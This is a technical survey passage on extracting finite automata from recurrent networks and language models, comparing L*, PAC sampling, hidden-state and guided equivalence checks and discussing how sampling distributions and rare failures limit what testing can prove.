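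Slimi and colleagues report the two kinds of disagreement separately and found none of either. But they don't say how many words they tested or how they chose them, and the value of a perfect score depends on both. With 100 independent random words and no disagreements, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. With 100,000 words, the limit is 0.003%. If the test used 100 random words of ten symbols, an automaton that rejects every word would score 100% for Tomita 1 about nine times out of ten.

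It also matters whether the extraction used the test words. One of Papazov and colleagues' methods extracts a machine that reproduces all the sample runs used to build it and leaves undefined any transition that did not occur in them. Its fidelity on those runs is therefore always perfect, so testing whether it matches the network requires new runs.

Huang and colleagues give a fuller account. They report the size of each DFA, use separate test runs, and measure precision and recall against the GRU's warnings. They report performance on the original task separately. On average, the DFAs kept 90.9% of the GRU's score for ranking runs about to fail above safe ones. A DFA could keep that much of the GRU's performance while giving its warnings at different steps, so this figure doesn't measure how closely the DFA's warnings match the GRU's. They have not yet measured performance on tasks and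 agents that were absent from the training data.

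## Which check finds the disagreements that others miss

The experiments so far used different networks and settings, so their results are hard to compare. In 2022, Muškardin and colleagues tried three of the checks under the same conditions. They trained LSTMs and GRUs with two hidden layers of 50 units until the networks classified every training and validation word correctly. They then ran L* separately with the hidden-state check of Weiss and colleagues (in its original implementation), with PAC sampling and with guided testing. Each extraction had a 500-second limit.

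The table gives the number of states in the final automaton for each Tomita language, with the number of counterexamples in brackets.

| Tomita language | States the language needs | Hidden-state check | PAC sampling | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3 | 5 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4 | 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
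| 5 | 4 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
| 7 | 5 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

Guided testing produced the largest automaton for every language except Tomita 4, where all three checks produced four states. Neither of the other two checks was consistently better. Sampling produced larger automata than the hidden-state check for four of the languages, but for Tomita 6 the hidden-state check found 67 counterexamples and sampling found only six.

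On Tomita 3, extraction with either the hidden-state check or sampling produced the exact five-state automaton for the language. The network had a perfect score, but guided testing then found words that it misclassifies, so the automaton does not match the network exactly.

### Why more states mean more disagreements found

L* gives two words separate states only if their rows in its table differ, so any DFA that matches the network must also send them to different states. Zuurmond (2024) proves in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks* that a hypothesis from L* never has more states than the smallest correct DFA. So if L* has reached 3,945 states, every DFA that matches the network has at least that many.

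This also gives a minimum for how often the five-state automaton is wrong. It sorts the 3,945 access words into five states and predicts the same row for every word in a state. The network's rows are all different, so the prediction can match at most one row per state, and at least 3,940 rows contain an error. The number of misclassified words may be smaller, because one word can fill several entries of the table.

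By the same argument, the smaller automata for every language except Tomita 4 must be wrong, even the one with 11,975 states. The largest automaton may also be wrong, because its size is only a lower limit on the number of states needed to match the network. For Tomita 4, all three checks may have missed the same disagreements.

Size is also a crude measure because a smaller automaton can be right about some words that a larger one gets wrong. Smetsers, Volpato and colleagues (2014) point out in *Bigger is Not Always Better* that this can happen even within one run of L*, where the shortest counterexample to a new hypothesis may be shorter than the shortest one to its predecessor. When L* splits a state, it also redirects transitions, and a transition that was wrong only for long words can become wrong for a short one.

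The number of states also grows unevenly. In one extraction for Tomita 3, the first counterexample to the five-state automaton led to a hypothesis with 60 states, and the next hypothesis had 350. An automaton's size doesn't indicate how often it disagrees with the network. For the first classifier in the TAYSIR competition, Muškardin and colleagues extracted automata with 200 and 7,708 states, but the larger one's error rate was only a little over a third lower.

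Neisarg Dave and colleagues interpret large automata differently in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*. They trained more than 3,000 networks and stopped some of them early, at 85% to 90% accuracy. From the networks stopped early, L* sometimes extracted automata with more than 100 states for Tomita 5 and 6, while clustering the hidden states gave automata close to the minimum size for those languages. They count this as instability in L* and a point in favour of clustering.

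The two groups measure against different targets. A four-state automaton may describe Tomita 5 very well, but it can't match a network from which L* has extracted 100 states. Dave and colleagues also observed that the result of L* depends heavily on the first counterexamples, so there is good reason not to give much weight to the exact size from a single run.

### Refuting automata that other checks had accepted

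An automaton's size doesn't show which disagreements a check has missed, so Muškardin and colleagues also searched for counterexamples to automata that the checks had accepted. They trained networks on balanced parentheses nested up to a fixed depth, such as five, and extracted automata with the hidden-state check and with PAC sampling. They then ran two kinds of guided test on the accepted automata. Random-W starts its tests from every state of the extracted automaton, and transition-focus favours symbols that change the state.

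The sampler used ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. It chose word lengths from 4 to 20 and drew symbols uniformly from the 28-symbol alphabet. It found one counterexample after 8 words and another after 2,163. The third hypothesis then agreed with the network on all 6,685 random words, the number set by the PAC formula.

| Check that accepted the automaton | Refuted by random-W after | Refuted by transition-focus after |
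|---|---|---|
| PAC sampling | 15 to 354 tests | 1 to 14 tests |
| Hidden-state check | 0.39 to 4.77 seconds | 0.01 to 0.03 seconds |

Each range covers six counterexamples. Random-W needed 166 tests on average to find a counterexample to the automaton that sampling had accepted, while transition-focus needed about seven. If the true probability of disagreement is at most ε, a random tester needs at least 1/ε words on average, which here is 1,000.

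All twelve counterexamples from random-W are correctly balanced words nested exactly three deep, such as ((isr(t)u)). The last counterexamples that the other two checks found, (()) and om(a(jvu)), are nested two deep. Both accepted automata therefore seem to miss the third level of nesting, a basic feature of the language, rather than some obscure mistake by the network.

Transition-focus found twelve words on which the network and the automaton disagreed. Ten were balanced, with parentheses nested three to five deep, and two were unbalanced, such as (y)k()(()v)m). Either the network or the automaton must have wrongly accepted each unbalanced word.

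The hidden-state check performed much worse here than in its designers' experiments, where it led to automata that handled eight levels of nesting. The networks were different, and the check is sensitive to how finely it first divides the hidden states and how many random words it adds. The result is therefore stronger evidence against accepting an automaton because it passed one such check than against looking inside the network in general.

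### One extraction round by round

For Tomita 3, Muškardin and colleagues recorded how many tests each method needed to refute each hypothesis.

| Round | States with PAC sampling | Random words needed | States with guided testing | Guided tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 33,929 | 5 | 1,428 |
| 4 | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
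| 6 | 46 | none found | 257 | 12 |
| 7 | | | 291 | 4 |
| 8 | | | 316 | 9 |
| 9 | | | 346 | 13 |
| 10 | | | 431 | |

The methods were equally quick in the first two rounds, when the hypothesis was still wrong about the language itself. From round three onwards, every counterexample was a mistake by the network. Random sampling needed 24 times as many tests as the guided method to find the first of these, and the gap then grew much wider. Guided testing reached 431 states after 1,610 tests, while random sampling needed 84,196 tests to reach 46 states.

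The first mistake is hard for either method to find. Across their experiments, Muškardin and colleagues needed several hundred guided tests to find ordinary counterexamples and up to 7,000 to find a network's first mistake. But once L* has processed the word that exposes this mistake, the hypothesis has new states for the faulty part of the network's behaviour, and random-W starts its next tests from those states. A sampler with a fixed distribution has to reach the same region by chance every time.

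This run must have used a stricter PAC setting than the one for parentheses. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the third test would have ended after 6,685 words and accepted the five-state automaton. With the same δ, the test could reach word 33,929 only if ε was below 0.0002. Sampling can therefore find some of the network's mistakes if the user runs a much longer test.

### What this implies for complete test suites

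A complete test suite, such as the W-method's, would be too large to replace the random guided tests in this comparison. Kocsis and colleagues note that this suite is polynomial in size only if the tested system has no more states than the hypothesis. A DFA that matches the Tomita 3 network needs at least 3,945 states, so for a five-state hypothesis the extra-state bound k must be at least 3,940. Over two symbols, the suite would then contain at least 2^3941 − 1 middle parts, a number with 1,187 digits.

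Nobody would have guessed such a value from the five-state automaton. The network had a perfect score, and its automaton was exactly the one the researchers had expected. A tester who generously allowed for ten extra states would still have been wrong by a factor of almost 400.

Vaandrager and Melse's version of the theorem, which limits the number of extra steps instead of extra states, is more feasible here. At most 3,071 states are reachable within nine steps of the hypothesis's five states, and at most 6,143 within ten. So k = 10 could be enough, and that suite has only 24,575 words. But the guarantee holds only if every state of the network's automaton lies within ten steps, and the experiment gives no evidence that this is true. The longest word in the suite has 16 symbols, so the suite can't reveal a mistake that the network makes only on longer words.

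### How strong the evidence is

Muškardin and colleagues were testing their own method, and they chose the settings for its competitors. They repeated each experiment but published only one representative run, chosen to be close to the average, so the tables don't show how much the results varied. The networks had only 100 hidden units, and the languages were tiny.

The checks can also search for different lengths of time under the same time limit. A PAC test stops as soon as a hypothesis has passed the required number of words, even if most of the 500 seconds remain, whereas a guided tester can keep searching for as long as its user likes. The final sizes in the table therefore depend on both how well each check searches and how soon it stops.

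The round-by-round run is better evidence because it counts tests. But a single round proves little, because the number of tests needed to find a rare disagreement varies widely. If random words refuted the five-state automaton at a rate of one in 33,929, a random tester would have about a 4% chance of succeeding within the 1,428 tests that the guided method needed. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the next six rounds. Guided testing never needed more than 124 tests in those rounds, while random sampling needed more than 20,000 in the two rounds where it succeeded.

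A single word on which the automaton and the network disagree is enough to refute the automaton, so the refutations do not depend on averages. Guided testing can therefore clearly find disagreements that the other two checks miss, but it is much less clear how often it does so and by what margin.

Defenders of PAC sampling can reply that none of this violates their bound. At ε = 0.001, the sampler guarantees with 99% confidence that the automaton and the network disagree on at most one random word in 1,000. The first disagreement with the five-state automaton appeared only after 33,928 random words. If the true error rate were above one in 11,000, the chance of going that long without a disagreement would be less than 5%. The error rate was therefore probably at least ten times lower than the bound, and on this view the thousands of extra states describe behaviour that the user had already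 agreed to ignore.

Muškardin and colleagues accept that the bound is valid but warn that it can give a false sense of security when the network's actual inputs don't follow the sampling distribution. They recommend guided testing when the expected inputs are unknown. Their experiment can't show whether the extra disagreements matter in practice, because the networks had no use outside the laboratory.

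### Later experiments

No other group appears to have repeated the three-way comparison. The code repository for the original experiments, DES-Lab's *Black-Box Extraction of RNN's Input-Output Behaviour via Automata Learning*, includes a sample run for a GRU trained on Tomita 2. The hidden-state check stopped at 3 states and sampling at 8, while guided testing had reached 26 when it ended after ten rounds. The ranking matches the published table, but the run comes from the same researchers.

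More recent work on the individual checks leaves the question open. Wickramasinghe and colleagues extracted the expected five states for Tomita 3 from both an LSTM and a GRU. The longest words in their test set had 15 symbols, and they did not try guided tests on longer words, where a network with a perfect score is most likely to go wrong. Zuurmond reports that L* with PAC sampling learned regular languages accurately but struggled with context-free ones. However, one would also expect a sampler to recover the intended automaton for a regular language if it missed the network's mistakes, as it did for Tomita 3.

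The best independent support for part of the 2022 result comes from a study of transformers. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, trained language models on eleven regular languages and extracted DFAs for the words that each model can generate when it skips improbable symbols. Their learner samples words from the model and gets more information from each one by comparing, after every symbol, whether the word could end there and which symbols could come next.

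This helps because few of the words a model generates can show that an automaton accepts too much. Suppose a model has learned Tomita 1 and generates only words of 1s. An automaton that accepts everything agrees with it on all of them, however many it generates. Checking whether a 0 could come next exposes the difference immediately, because the automaton allows it and the model doesn't.

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared this learner with ordinary L* on six languages. Under their rule, the model could generate about 99.5% of the sampled words. For two languages of nested brackets, the new learner recovered the correct automaton from about 100 words, while L* failed even with 1,000. On parity, the language of words with an odd number of 1s, L* found no disagreements. The new learner extracted an automaton with more than the two states that the language needs, and the researchers used it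 to find incorrect words that the model could generate. All the words they had sampled from their imperfect models were correct, so inspecting those samples would not have revealed the errors.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also found that the automata underlying poorly trained models typically have thousands of states, of which their algorithm identified about 1,000 before it became too slow. This supports the finding that a network trained on a tiny language can conceal a very large automaton, but not the ranking of the three checks, because they tried neither guided testing nor a hidden-state check. In their experiments, training the models for longer removed the errors.

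## How the result depends on the sampling distribution

A PAC guarantee limits how often a given network and automaton disagree on words from a given distribution. A fidelity score also depends on its test set. If the words come from a different distribution, the guarantee no longer applies, and the score can change greatly even though both models stay the same.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines fidelity only with respect to a stated distribution. He splits the inputs into regions and shows that the overall error is the average of the errors in each region, weighted by the probability of drawing an input from that region. A region that the tester almost never samples therefore adds almost nothing to the overall error, even if its own error is large.

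### The third level of nesting

In the balanced-parentheses experiment by Muškardin and colleagues, PAC sampling accepted an automaton that missed the third level of nesting. This happened because of how the sampler generated words, which had 4 to 20 symbols, with all lengths and all 28 symbols equally likely.

Take the words whose parentheses, ignoring the letters, read exactly (()). In a word of n symbols, there are C(n,4) ways to place the four parentheses. Each of those places must hold one particular symbol out of 28, and each of the other n − 4 places must hold one of the 26 letters. The probability is

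C(n,4) × (1/28)⁴ × (26/28)^(n−4).

The average over the 17 lengths is about 0.00074, or one word in 1,350. For words with six parentheses that read ((())), the same calculation gives about 0.0000058, or one word in 173,000.

The published run is consistent with these figures. The sampler took 2,163 words to find om(a(jvu)), whose brackets are (()), and the chance of needing at least that many is about 20%. The third query, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, used 6,685 words. The chance that at least one of them has the brackets ((())) is about 4%.

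Other patterns, such as ((()())), also reach the third level but are much rarer. Suppose the network classifies all these words correctly, and the automaton handles two levels but rejects everything deeper. The automaton then misclassifies roughly six random words in a million. This error rate is about 170 times lower than the permitted one, so accepting the automaton is the correct result of the PAC test. The sampler would need about 780,000 words to have a 99% chance of finding a mistake.

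The picture changes if the sampler draws words differently:

| How the sampler draws words | Words that read (()) | Words that read ((())) | Chance that 6,685 words include ((())) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All symbols equally likely, 4 to 20 symbols | 1 in 1,350 | 1 in 173,000 | 4% |
| All symbols equally likely, exactly 22 symbols | 1 in 319 | 1 in 21,100 | 27% |
| Parentheses half the time, 4 to 20 symbols | 1 in 136 | 1 in 566 | over 99.99% |

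With the last distribution, the two-level automaton's error is at least 0.18%. That exceeds ε, and the same test would almost certainly reject the automaton it accepted before.

Weiss and colleagues used random words to extract a two-level automaton from their GRU, and it disagreed with the network on 12.9% of the training words. Nested parentheses were common in those words because the researchers had written a special generator for the balanced ones and made the unbalanced ones by slightly altering balanced ones. On uniformly random words of 4 to 20 symbols, a two-level automaton would have an error rate about 20,000 times lower, if the network classifies those words correctly.

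### Carrying the bound over to use

Sometimes a guarantee for test words also gives one for the words that the network receives in use. Let T(w) be the probability of the word w in testing and U(w) its probability in use. Suppose that no word is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, so U(w) ≤ c × T(w) for every word. If D is the set of words on which the network and automaton disagree, then

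error in use = Σ U(w) ≤ c × Σ T(w) = c × error in testing ≤ cε,

where both sums run over the words in D. The last step holds whenever the PAC guarantee does, so the confidence remains 1 − δ.

For example, suppose the tester samples word lengths evenly from 4 to 20, but every word in use has 20 symbols. If all symbols are equally likely in both cases, each 20-symbol word is 17 times as likely in use as in testing, so an error bound of 0.1% in testing becomes 1.7% in use. The actual error may rise much less. For instance, words whose parentheses form ((())) when other symbols are ignored are only about five times as common among 20-symbol words as in the whole test distribution. The error reaches the bound only if all the disagreements fall on words whose probability rises by the full factor c.

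A change in symbol frequencies is much more damaging, because its effect multiplies with each symbol in the word. If parentheses make up half the symbols that occur in actual use, each one is seven times as likely as in uniform testing. A word of 20 parentheses is then 7²⁰ (about 80 quadrillion) times as likely. With c that large, cε is far above 1 and the bound is useless.

If use includes words that testing never draws, no finite c exists. Suppose the network counts nesting correctly, the tester draws words of up to 20 symbols, and every word in use is a balanced word of 50 symbols nested more than ten deep. An automaton that tracks nesting to depth ten and rejects anything deeper is right about every test word, because a balanced word of up to 20 symbols nests at most ten deep. But it wrongly rejects every word in use, so its error is zero in testing and 100% in use.

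If only a share u of the words in use lies outside the tested range, the error in use is at most cε + u, where c applies to the words inside that range. For example, if the tester draws only words of up to 20 symbols and 2% of the words in use are longer, the bound cannot fall below 2%, however many words the tester draws.

### Extra tests for an uncertain distribution

Engineers who test safety software also have to allow for differences between the inputs used in testing and those met in use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, consider systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They divide the possible emergencies into classes and assume that the system passes every test. If the proportions of the classes in use differ from those in testing, the upper limit on the failure probability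 is multiplied by at most the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share in testing.

In one example, 3,000 tests support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, belong to one rare class. If that class makes up 10.2% of emergencies in actual use, which is 51 times its share of the tests, the limit rises to about 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%. Adding 300 tests of the rare class lowers the limit to about 0.22%, and adding 300 tests to each of the five classes restores the original 0.1%.

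The same remedy works for words. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate the number of extra tests by multiplying the total number of tests by the possible increase in a class's share. If the share of the word ((())) could rise by one percentage point, a tester who draws 6,685 words needs 67 extra copies of it, and the two-level automaton would fail on the first copy.

However, the tester has to know in advance that nesting depth matters. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate within each class is the same in testing as in use. If a network miscounts parentheses only after a long run of letters, 67 words without such runs would not expose the mistake.

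### Distributions that extraction teams have used

Choosing a word's length uniformly and then each of its symbols uniformly is a natural default because it requires no knowledge of the task. Each length gets the same total probability, so any particular short word is far more likely to be drawn than any particular long one. This sampling therefore finds errors on very short words quickly, but it is slow to find errors that depend on a particular combination of symbols, especially when the alphabet is large.

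Mayr and colleagues tried several sampling distributions in the TAYSIR competition. For classifiers 2 to 7, they drew words of exactly 22 symbols. All six extractions passed the PAC test, and the automata made almost no errors on the hidden test words. According to Eyraud and colleagues, these networks came from *MLRegTest*, whose test words all have at least 20 symbols, so the fixed length was close to the lengths used for scoring. L* also runs the network on shorter words to fill its table, but the PAC guarantee covers only words of 22 symbols, so it would still hold if the network rejected every word of 21 symbols.

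For classifiers 9, 10 and 11, Mayr and colleagues got better results when they copied string lengths from the validation data, although none of these extractions passed the PAC test. They still drew each symbol uniformly, so the strings for classifier 11, which reads proteins, had realistic lengths but unrealistic amino acid sequences.

Validation data also depends on how it was selected. Nicolas Buton, who developed the competition's protein dataset, grouped sequences that were at least 40% identical and kept only one representative of each group in the validation and test sets. A group with thousands of known proteins therefore counts no more than a group with one. This prevents large groups from dominating the score, but a laboratory that mostly studies one large group would give the network a very different mix of sequences.

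Another option is to test every word up to some length, but this leaves longer words untested and requires many tests when the alphabet is large. Of the roughly 500 million words of up to six symbols in the parentheses benchmark, only one is ((())). Mayr and colleagues had some success using all short words for the competition's language models, but sampling words with lengths taken from the validation data gave better scores on nine of the ten models.

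If the network is a language model, it can also generate the test words. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, extract automata that give a probability for each next symbol. They draw some words from the network and others from the hypothesis automaton, and compare the two models' predictions after every prefix. If any symbol's probability differs by more than a chosen tolerance, they have a counterexample.

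Words sampled from the network test the hypothesis on sequences that the network is likely to generate. Words sampled from the hypothesis include sequences that the network would rarely generate, where the hypothesis may have learned the wrong transitions. Weiss and colleagues found this simple combination effective enough in practice. But the words sampled from the hypothesis follow a new distribution each time the hypothesis changes, so the combined test has no fixed distribution.

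### A reference language model

In his master's thesis, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), Marzouk proposes choosing the distribution before extraction begins. He objects that existing methods treat all input strings as equally important. An automaton extracted from a network that judges whether a sentence is positive should classify "I am happy" correctly, but its answer to "Be to tree" hardly matters.

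His framework adds a reference language model, which gives every word a probability. The error of an automaton is the probability that it disagrees with the network on a word drawn from this model. A learner can use the model to draw random words, look up a word's probability, or go through words from most to least probable.

An automaton passes Marzouk's test if its error is at most ε above the lowest error that DFAs can approach. He chose this criterion because the network's language may not be regular. Even then, a large enough DFA can get arbitrarily close to zero error on any distribution, so the criterion is the same as requiring an error of at most ε.

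Marzouk works out how many words two kinds of learner need. One draws random words from the reference model, labels them with the network and looks for a DFA that makes few errors on them without becoming too large. Marzouk assumes that the size of the DFA needed for an error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε. With s symbols in the alphabet, the learner then needs a number of words of the order of

(s log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε³.

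At ε = 0.01, 1/ε³ alone is a million, whereas a PAC test of a first hypothesis takes 530 words. The first number is larger because this learner has a harder task, which is to find the automaton without choosing its own queries or receiving counterexamples. Finding the best DFA for the sample may also take too much computation, a problem that Marzouk leaves aside.

The other learner takes the most probable words first. If the probability of drawing a word of at least t symbols is at most e^(−t/2), words of ten or more symbols have a total probability of at most 0.7%. An automaton that matches the network on all shorter words therefore has an error below 1%. This guarantee has no failure probability δ, because the procedure is not random.

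There are only 1,023 words of up to nine symbols with a two-symbol alphabet, but about 11 trillion with 28 symbols. Marzouk calls the bound catastrophic for large alphabets such as those of natural language. In practice the learner may need far fewer words than the bound, because the bound has to cover the case where all words of the same length are equally likely. In real language, a small share of the possible sentences accounts for most of the probability.

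With these results, the tester no longer has to decide which words to draw, but does have to ask whether the reference model resembles actual use. If it does not, the error in use still depends on c. Most neural language models give every word some probability, so c is finite for words up to any fixed length. It can still be very large if users often send words to which the model gives very low probability.

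### Different scores for the same copy

Research on model stealing provides recent measurements of how much the choice of inputs matters. In this kind of attack, someone queries a classifier and trains a copy on its answers. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, a study from October 2026, measured how often such copies agreed with the original on 10,000 test images and on 4,000 images with random pixel values. These are some of their results for conventional networks:

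| Images used to train the original | Method of copying | Agreement on test images | Agreement on random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Papernot | 96.1% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | Papernot | 24.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | COLOR | 30.7% | 14.6% |

The Papernot method changes each image in the direction that most increases the copy's error, while COLOR shifts the brightness of each colour channel at random. When Moshruba and Parsa compared four copies on CIFAR-10, the one made with COLOR had the highest agreement with the original network on test images and the lowest on random images. Agreement on random images varied by up to 18 percentage points between runs, but the gap between COLOR and Papernot was 51 points.

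High agreement on random images may only mean that the original model gives most of them the same label. Agreement on test images is more useful to someone who wants to replace the original, but random images may reveal differences that never appear on ordinary images.

Scores can also vary between regions of realistic data. Burger used simple models to imitate a small neural network around 50 points near its decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the simple models' probabilities and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood of each point but 0.1094 close to the point itself, the part the simple model was meant to explain. Only a small share of the sampled inputs lay that close, so they had little influence on the overall score.

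*Faithful to What?* (2025) trained a linear model to imitate a network trained on Californian house prices. The training data for both models covered the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity stayed stable for the highest incomes but fell to 0.289 for the lowest tenth. So a shift in the inputs doesn't always reduce fidelity, and a tester can't predict the effect from its size alone.

### When nobody knows the distribution in use

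These results can support the view that testers should first model how people will use a system. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) takes this approach to testing AI systems. The tester estimates the probability of each class of situation and uses the estimates to decide how many tests are enough. If existing tests cover the classes in the wrong proportions, the tester can give more weight to results from classes that are more common in use.

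The correct weight for each word w is U(w)/T(w), whose largest value is c. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the existing work on such weights assumes that the ratio is bounded or known exactly. Reweighting also cannot account for disagreements on words the tester never drew, so if the network and automaton agreed on all 6,685 words drawn, the estimated error is zero whatever the weights.

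Testers often have to guess the sampling distribution, which is the case against fixing one. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) argues that it is difficult, if not impossible, to know the exact pattern of use before releasing software. In its two-module example, a testing plan is optimal if each module handles half of the use. When the first module's true share is 62%, the expected reliability falls 3.4% short. The paper recommends plans that work reasonably well for a range of possible patterns.

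Guided testing, which Muškardin and colleagues recommend in this situation, avoids having to guess which words users will send, but it gives no limit on how often the network and automaton will disagree in use. Any such limit requires some assumption about those words.

A tester who makes that assumption can still include guided tests in the same sample by tossing a coin for each word and drawing it either from the distribution expected in use or from a guided tester. No word is then more than twice as likely in use as in this mixture, so c is at most 2. If the test passes, the error in use is at most 2ε, even though the guided half changes with every hypothesis.

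To keep the limit for use at 0.1%, the tester sets ε to 0.0005, which doubles the sample. In the parentheses experiment, the third query would grow from 6,685 words to 13,370. About half would still come from the uniform distribution and probably miss the third level of nesting. The other half would be guided tests, and random-W found each of its counterexamples with at most 354 such tests.

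## Why rare, safety-critical disagreements pass undetected

People often extract an automaton to prove that a network will never do something dangerous. The proof covers only the automaton, but Mayr and colleagues worked out what it implies for the network once the automaton has passed a PAC test. A safety property here is a set of forbidden words, which the network must never accept. If the automaton accepts none of them, it disagrees with the network on every forbidden word the network accepts. With confidence 1 − δ, the two disagree on at most a share ε of words drawn from the sampling distribution, so the network violates the property on at most that share.

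The automaton may accept a forbidden word that the network rejects. This happened with a cruise-control network whose rule was that the driver must accelerate between one braking and the next. Five of the seven automata that Mayr and colleagues extracted within the time limit accepted words that broke this rule, but the network rejected every forbidden word they found using these automata. They then drew two million random words for each of the five automata and found no violation by the network. Running the network exposes such false alarms, but inspecting the automaton cannot reveal a forbidden word that only the network accepts.

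### A log classifier that missed no anomalies

In one case study by Mayr and colleagues, a network did well in ordinary testing but still broke a simple rule. They trained an LSTM on 4,856 normal logs from Hadoop, a system that stores files across many computers. Each log is a sequence drawn from 29 message types. The network predicts the probability of each next message, and the classifier multiplies these probabilities to get one for the whole log. If the result is above 2 × 10⁻⁷, the classifier labels the log normal.

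On a test set of 33,600 logs, half of them anomalous, the classifier never labelled an anomalous log normal. All its errors, 2.65% of the total, were false alarms. But 13 of the 29 message types never occur in the normal training logs, so the researchers also checked whether the classifier rejects every log that contains one. In all ten runs, they found such logs that the classifier accepted, and finding the first took a few seconds on average. The extracted automaton shows that the classifier accepts logs with one of these messages in first or second place.

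The fixed threshold is a likely reason. Each additional message lowers a log's probability, so a short log can stay above the threshold even if it contains a very improbable message. A test set with few such logs would not reveal the problem.

### What ε permits

A bound of ε = 0.001 permits an average of up to 1,000 disagreements per million inputs, and all of them could be violations of the safety property. To reduce that average to at most 0.01, the tester would need ε = 10⁻⁸. With δ = 0.01, the first PAC test would then take about 530 million words instead of 5,299.

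The bound also depends only on how often disagreements occur. A disagreement that releases a car's brakes counts the same as one that delays a payment by a minute. If dangerous situations make up 0.01% of inputs, an automaton can disagree with the network on all of them and still meet a bound of 0.1%.

### A combination lock

Suppose a network accepts only words that begin with one particular sequence of 20 symbols, each 0 or 1. Accepting a word opens a valve that must stay shut. The extracted automaton has one state and rejects every word, so it is easy to prove that the automaton never opens the valve.

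A random word of 20 or more symbols begins with the sequence with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million. The chance that a PAC test with 5,299 such words includes it is

1 − (1 − 1/2^20)^5,299 ≈ 0.5%.

The hypothesis therefore passes 99.5% of the time, and this is the correct result because its true error is about 1,000 times smaller than ε. But anyone who knows the sequence can open the valve on every attempt. This is an extreme case of the words in use differing from the words in testing.

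Guided testing does no better if no partial sequence changes the output. The network rejects every word except the full 20-symbol sequence, even the first 19 symbols of it. L* therefore does not add a state, and a random-W test of its one-state hypothesis is just a random word. A complete W-method suite with k = 19 would include the sequence among about two million words, but each symbol added to the lock would double that number.

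The hidden state must keep track of the sequence for the network to respond to the last symbol. The hidden-state check of Weiss and colleagues would probably still miss the disagreement, because it splits a region only when the hypothesis puts two words from that region in different states, and this hypothesis has only one state.

The search becomes much easier if the network's output also changes halfway through the lock's sequence. Suppose the tenth correct symbol makes the network accept, and the twentieth makes it reject again. About one random word in 1,000 reveals the first change. L* can then build an automaton with 12 states, one for each number of correct symbols from zero to ten and one for words with a wrong symbol. The random-W method starts one test in 12 from the state after ten correct symbols, and a random walk of ten more symbols completes the sequence with probability 1/1,024.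 About one guided test in 12,300 therefore finds the second change, compared with about one random word in a million.

Nested parentheses are an easier case because each additional level of nesting changes the output on some fairly short word. This helps explain why guided testing found the third level so quickly. A network's dangerous mistakes may not produce similar signs on short words.

### How many tests a low failure rate requires

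The same arithmetic limits any test that relies on random words. Setting (1 − q)^m, the chance that m random words reveal no disagreement, to 5% gives the largest probability of disagreement, q, that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

q ≈ ln 20 / m ≈ 3/m.

A claim that disagreements occur at most once in a billion words needs about 3 billion tests without a disagreement. The Hadoop classifier's perfect record on 16,800 anomalous logs supports a limit of about 0.018%, but only for logs like those in the test set.

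Engineers who test safety-critical software face the same problem. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish the reliability that aircraft software needs. Their example is a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. If the system processes ten inputs per second, the permitted failure rate is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

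The last column of this table uses a speed of 24,000 words per second, roughly what Mayr and colleagues achieved with their small balanced-parentheses network.

| Highest acceptable rate of disagreement | Tests needed without a disagreement | Time at 24,000 words per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 35 hours |
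| 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1,400 years |

Repairing each fault as it appears does not remove the limit. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of this process to data from six programs. In their model, finding just the last bug that must be fixed to reach the required rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. In one military command system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. L* with random sampling also tends to find common disagreements before rare ones.

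Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a long run without failure says about the future. For an observer with no other evidence about the failure rate, the chance of no failure in a further period t after a failure-free period t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running as long again without one. By the same reasoning, if 5,299 test words reveal no disagreement, the chance that the next million words will contain none is about 0.5%. An observer who already has strong reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but those reasons must come from something other than the tests.

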